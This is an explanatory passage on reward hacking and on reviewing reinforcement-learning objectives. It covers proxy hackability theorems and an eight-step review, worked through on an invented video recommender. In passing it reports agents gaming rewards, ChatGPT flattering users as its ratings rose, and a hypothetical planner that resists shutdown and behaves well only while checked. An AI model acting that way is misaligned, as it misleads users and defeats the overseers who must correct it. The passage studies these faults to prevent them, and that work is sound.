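| 1% | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The best policy switches at a share of about 2.03%. The objective works as intended just below that, so a designer who tested it at 2% would find no fault.

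The environment matters as well as the formula. If the agent could leave the common state half the time (ε = 0.5), staying at the means would become better only once the share of value exceeded 58%. According to Marklund and colleagues, an objective is this fragile when the agent can't return often to high-reward states and can easily return to promising states that give little reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too restrictive for real tasks.

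But the same thing has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and the game ends when the level is complete. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgements stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. People often choose between options by thinking ahead, so a reward learned from their choices can easily contain value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under one simple model of such choices, a standard learning method recovers the value instead of the reward.

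Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it pays for changes in value, not for value itself.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues asked how close a proxy, meaning the reward the designer writes, has to be to the true reward. They call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite orders. Their main theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and actions in which the agent may follow any policy, including those that act at random. In these environments, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return.

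For example, the owner of a cleaning robot might want the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and value each at 1, while the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, the proxy is safe, because any difference in proxy score is at least 1 and the kitchen can offset at most 1. This no longer holds once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. One that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen has a lower proxy score, 0.9, but a higher true score, 1.9.

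Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or almost deterministic doesn't help. With a finite list of policies, there is always a proxy that works and is neither constant nor identical to the true reward, though it may be hard to find.

Unhackability is a demanding standard, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny and training is unlikely to reach either one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, and they suggest measuring how likely training is to reach the misranked policies. For a reviewer, the theorem mainly means that an objective can't be approved on its wording alone, and that the review also has to consider which policies training is likely to produce.

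### Whether ordinary debugging is enough

Many developers would say that testing reveals such faults and somebody then fixes them. When an agent in a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting bonuses, anyone watching could see the fault. Skalse and colleagues themselves note that, with some care, reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known cases are benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. Some people add that companies may have to solve the problem anyway to make their systems much more capable.

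Critics reply that debugging works only as long as the agent doesn't plan around it. A sufficiently good planner will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to avoid. It may then behave well whenever anyone is checking, so the developers find nothing to fix. On this view, the method will keep producing impressive results until it fails irreversibly.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes part of this case mathematically, for fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough agent with such an objective produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount gives valuable results. The proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy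 for its proxy, which most training does not achieve, and that nobody corrects the objective along the way.

Debugging would catch some of the faults in earlier sections, such as the bonus that taught an agent to step back and forth between two squares. It is less effective against slow feedback loops and against faults that also improve test results, as when ChatGPT began to flatter its users and its ratings rose. These faults can arise without a clever agent, as can a habit that spreads because each instance looks harmless, like the goblins. They are reason enough to review a recommender's objective before training. The critics' argument matters more for an agent that makes long plans and could act on what it knows about its developers.

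Each repair may also leave the underlying fault in place. Marklund and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and it loses the patient once they recover, so it earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. Its provider would notice and correct this, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step.

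### A review in eight steps

The review starts with the steps that need no training. Whenever a step leads the reviewer to change the objective, the changed terms go through the review again from the first step.

| Step | Evidence it should produce | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram | Every path from the agent's actions to each term, marked as intended or not | Engineers who run the data pipeline, with staff who deal with users |
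| Algebra | How much of each term survives cancellation, and what the agent gains by ending or prolonging an episode | Somebody who knows the mathematics and didn't write the objective |
| Removal test | Behaviour with and without each term, over several training runs | An engineer who knows how much results vary between runs |
| Nudge test | The loop gain and its margin of error, early in training and again later | A statistician, with an engineer who knows how long one round takes |
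| Discount sweep | The values of γ at which the best policy changes, beside the predicted thresholds | The designer for the numbers, and whoever answers for users' interests for which influence is acceptable |
| Equalisation check | Each group's outcome separately, and the reward for making the better-off group worse off | People from the groups concerned |
| Monitoring after release | Outcomes that no term measures, compared with users on the old system | Somebody who can withdraw the system and isn't paid according to its reward |
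| Reward report | A written record of the objective, the tests and the reasons for each choice | Regulators, auditors and civil society groups |

Reviewers should also note on the diagram what each measured quantity stands for. When they run the removal test, they should log how much each reward term varies within a group of responses.

Two of Knox and colleagues' checks complement the algebra, and people with no technical training can help with both. One is to describe two possible outcomes, one of which people agree is better, and see whether the objective also scores it higher. The other is to find the indifference point, the level of risk at which taking a gamble and declining it have the same expected score, and ask whether a sensible person would take that risk.

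The report comes last in the table, but the designer should start writing it at the first step. Gilbert and colleagues proposed reward reports as living documents. A report records which kinds of feedback the designers considered, which measures of performance they looked at, and why they chose the system's states, actions and rewards. It also states when the designers must revise it, for example after an evaluation of how the released system behaves. Gilbert and colleagues want outside parties to be able to audit these choices and challenge them in court.

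Knox and colleagues recommend that publications also give the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. These are easy to leave out, and any of them can change which policy is best.

### Reviewing the video app

Suppose the video app's team proposes the following objective, with γ = 0.99 and monthly retraining. All the numbers in this example are invented.

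reward = clicks + 0.5 × (topics − the user's 30-visit average) − 10 × complaints − 2 × gap

English speakers make up 90% of users and average 3 clicks per visit, while Welsh speakers average 2. The gap is the difference between these two averages. The team averages the reward over all users.

The diagram turns up the unintended paths already described, through users' tastes to later clicks and through departures to complaints and the gap.

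The algebra shows that this variety bonus keeps only 14% of its weight, so the team replaces it with a plain count of topics. The indifference point for complaints is also too high. At a weight of 10, the agent gains by showing any video that brings one extra click with less than a 10% risk of a complaint. Support staff say they would accept at most 2%, so the team raises the weight to 50.

Next, the team trains the agent in a simulator with and without each term. Removing the variety bonus lowers the average number of topics per visit from 3.4 to 2.1, while repeated runs differ by only about 0.2. Removing the complaints penalty raises complaints from 3 to 8 per 1,000 visits. However, monthly departures are 4% with the penalty and 3% without it, so part of the reduction in complaints comes from losing the people who complain. The team decides to count each departure as a complaint.

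For the nudge test, the team raises the share of celebrity gossip from 10% to 14% in one of two copies. A month later the copies show 12.8% and 10%, so the gain is 2.8/4 = 0.7. With the weight on clicks set to zero, the gain is only 0.2, so most of the feedback comes through clicks. The margin of error on the 0.7 is 0.15 either way, so a lasting change could grow to between 2.2 and 6.7 times its original size. The team then fills one slot in twenty at random and estimates users' interests from those slots alone. On a second test, the gain is 0.4, and the range falls to between 1.3 and 2.2 times.

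The discount sweep has to separate two kinds of influence. Making a user easier to please still has a threshold of 0.952. Introducing an unfamiliar topic, which loses one click now and adds 0.1 to each later visit, had a threshold of 0.909. The new variety bonus offsets half of the lost click, so this threshold falls to 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.83. The simulator's best policy switches near 0.83 and 0.952, and again at 0.97, which nobody can explain. The team sets γ to 0.9 and records the unexplained switch in the report. It then repeats the nudge test, and the gain is still about 0.4.

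Next, the team runs the equalisation check. The clicks and gap terms now total 2.9 − 2 = 0.9. Serving English speakers worse, until both groups averaged 2 clicks, would raise this to 2. The team therefore replaces the gap penalty with a bonus of 0.1 times the average clicks of whichever group is behind, so each click by a Welsh speaker counts double. Lowering the English speakers' average now only reduces reward. The change also affects the discount sweep, because the threshold for introducing a Welsh speaker to a new topic is now 1.5/(0.2 + 1.5), or 0.88, which is still just below 0.9.

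The revised objective is

reward = clicks + 0.5 × topics − 50 × (complaints + departures) + 0.1 × clicks in the group that is behind

After release, 5% of users keep the old recommender for a year. Each month the team asks a sample from both groups whether they were glad they spent time on the app. If users of the new system score three points lower, a named manager outside the recommendation team must withdraw the new system. At a gain of 0.4, 94% of the gossip loop's effect appears within three rounds, so three months would be long enough if that were the only loop.

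### Faults that would still slip through

The people who make the videos also respond to the recommender. If they see that short, loud videos get more slots, they will make more of them, and this loop may take a year to complete. Comparing the two groups of users won't reveal the loop, because both groups choose from the same changing supply of videos.

The agent can avoid the new penalty on departures by making the app worth returning to, but also by showing serials that always end on a cliffhanger. The monthly survey may not distinguish between the two for as long as users enjoy the habit. The team should add the cliffhanger path to the diagram, but the diagram won't show how many users stay because of the cliffhangers.

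The nudge test covered only gossip. A loop that favours longer or angrier videos could have a gain of 0.9 without anyone measuring it. The team can't nudge every behaviour, so it has to guess which ones are likely to grow. The simulator has a similar weakness, since it contains only the reactions its developers thought of.

The survey also stops being independent if the company keeps whichever version scores best on it. Choosing versions this way adds an outer loop around training, so the team needs a new measure that isn't used to make the choice.
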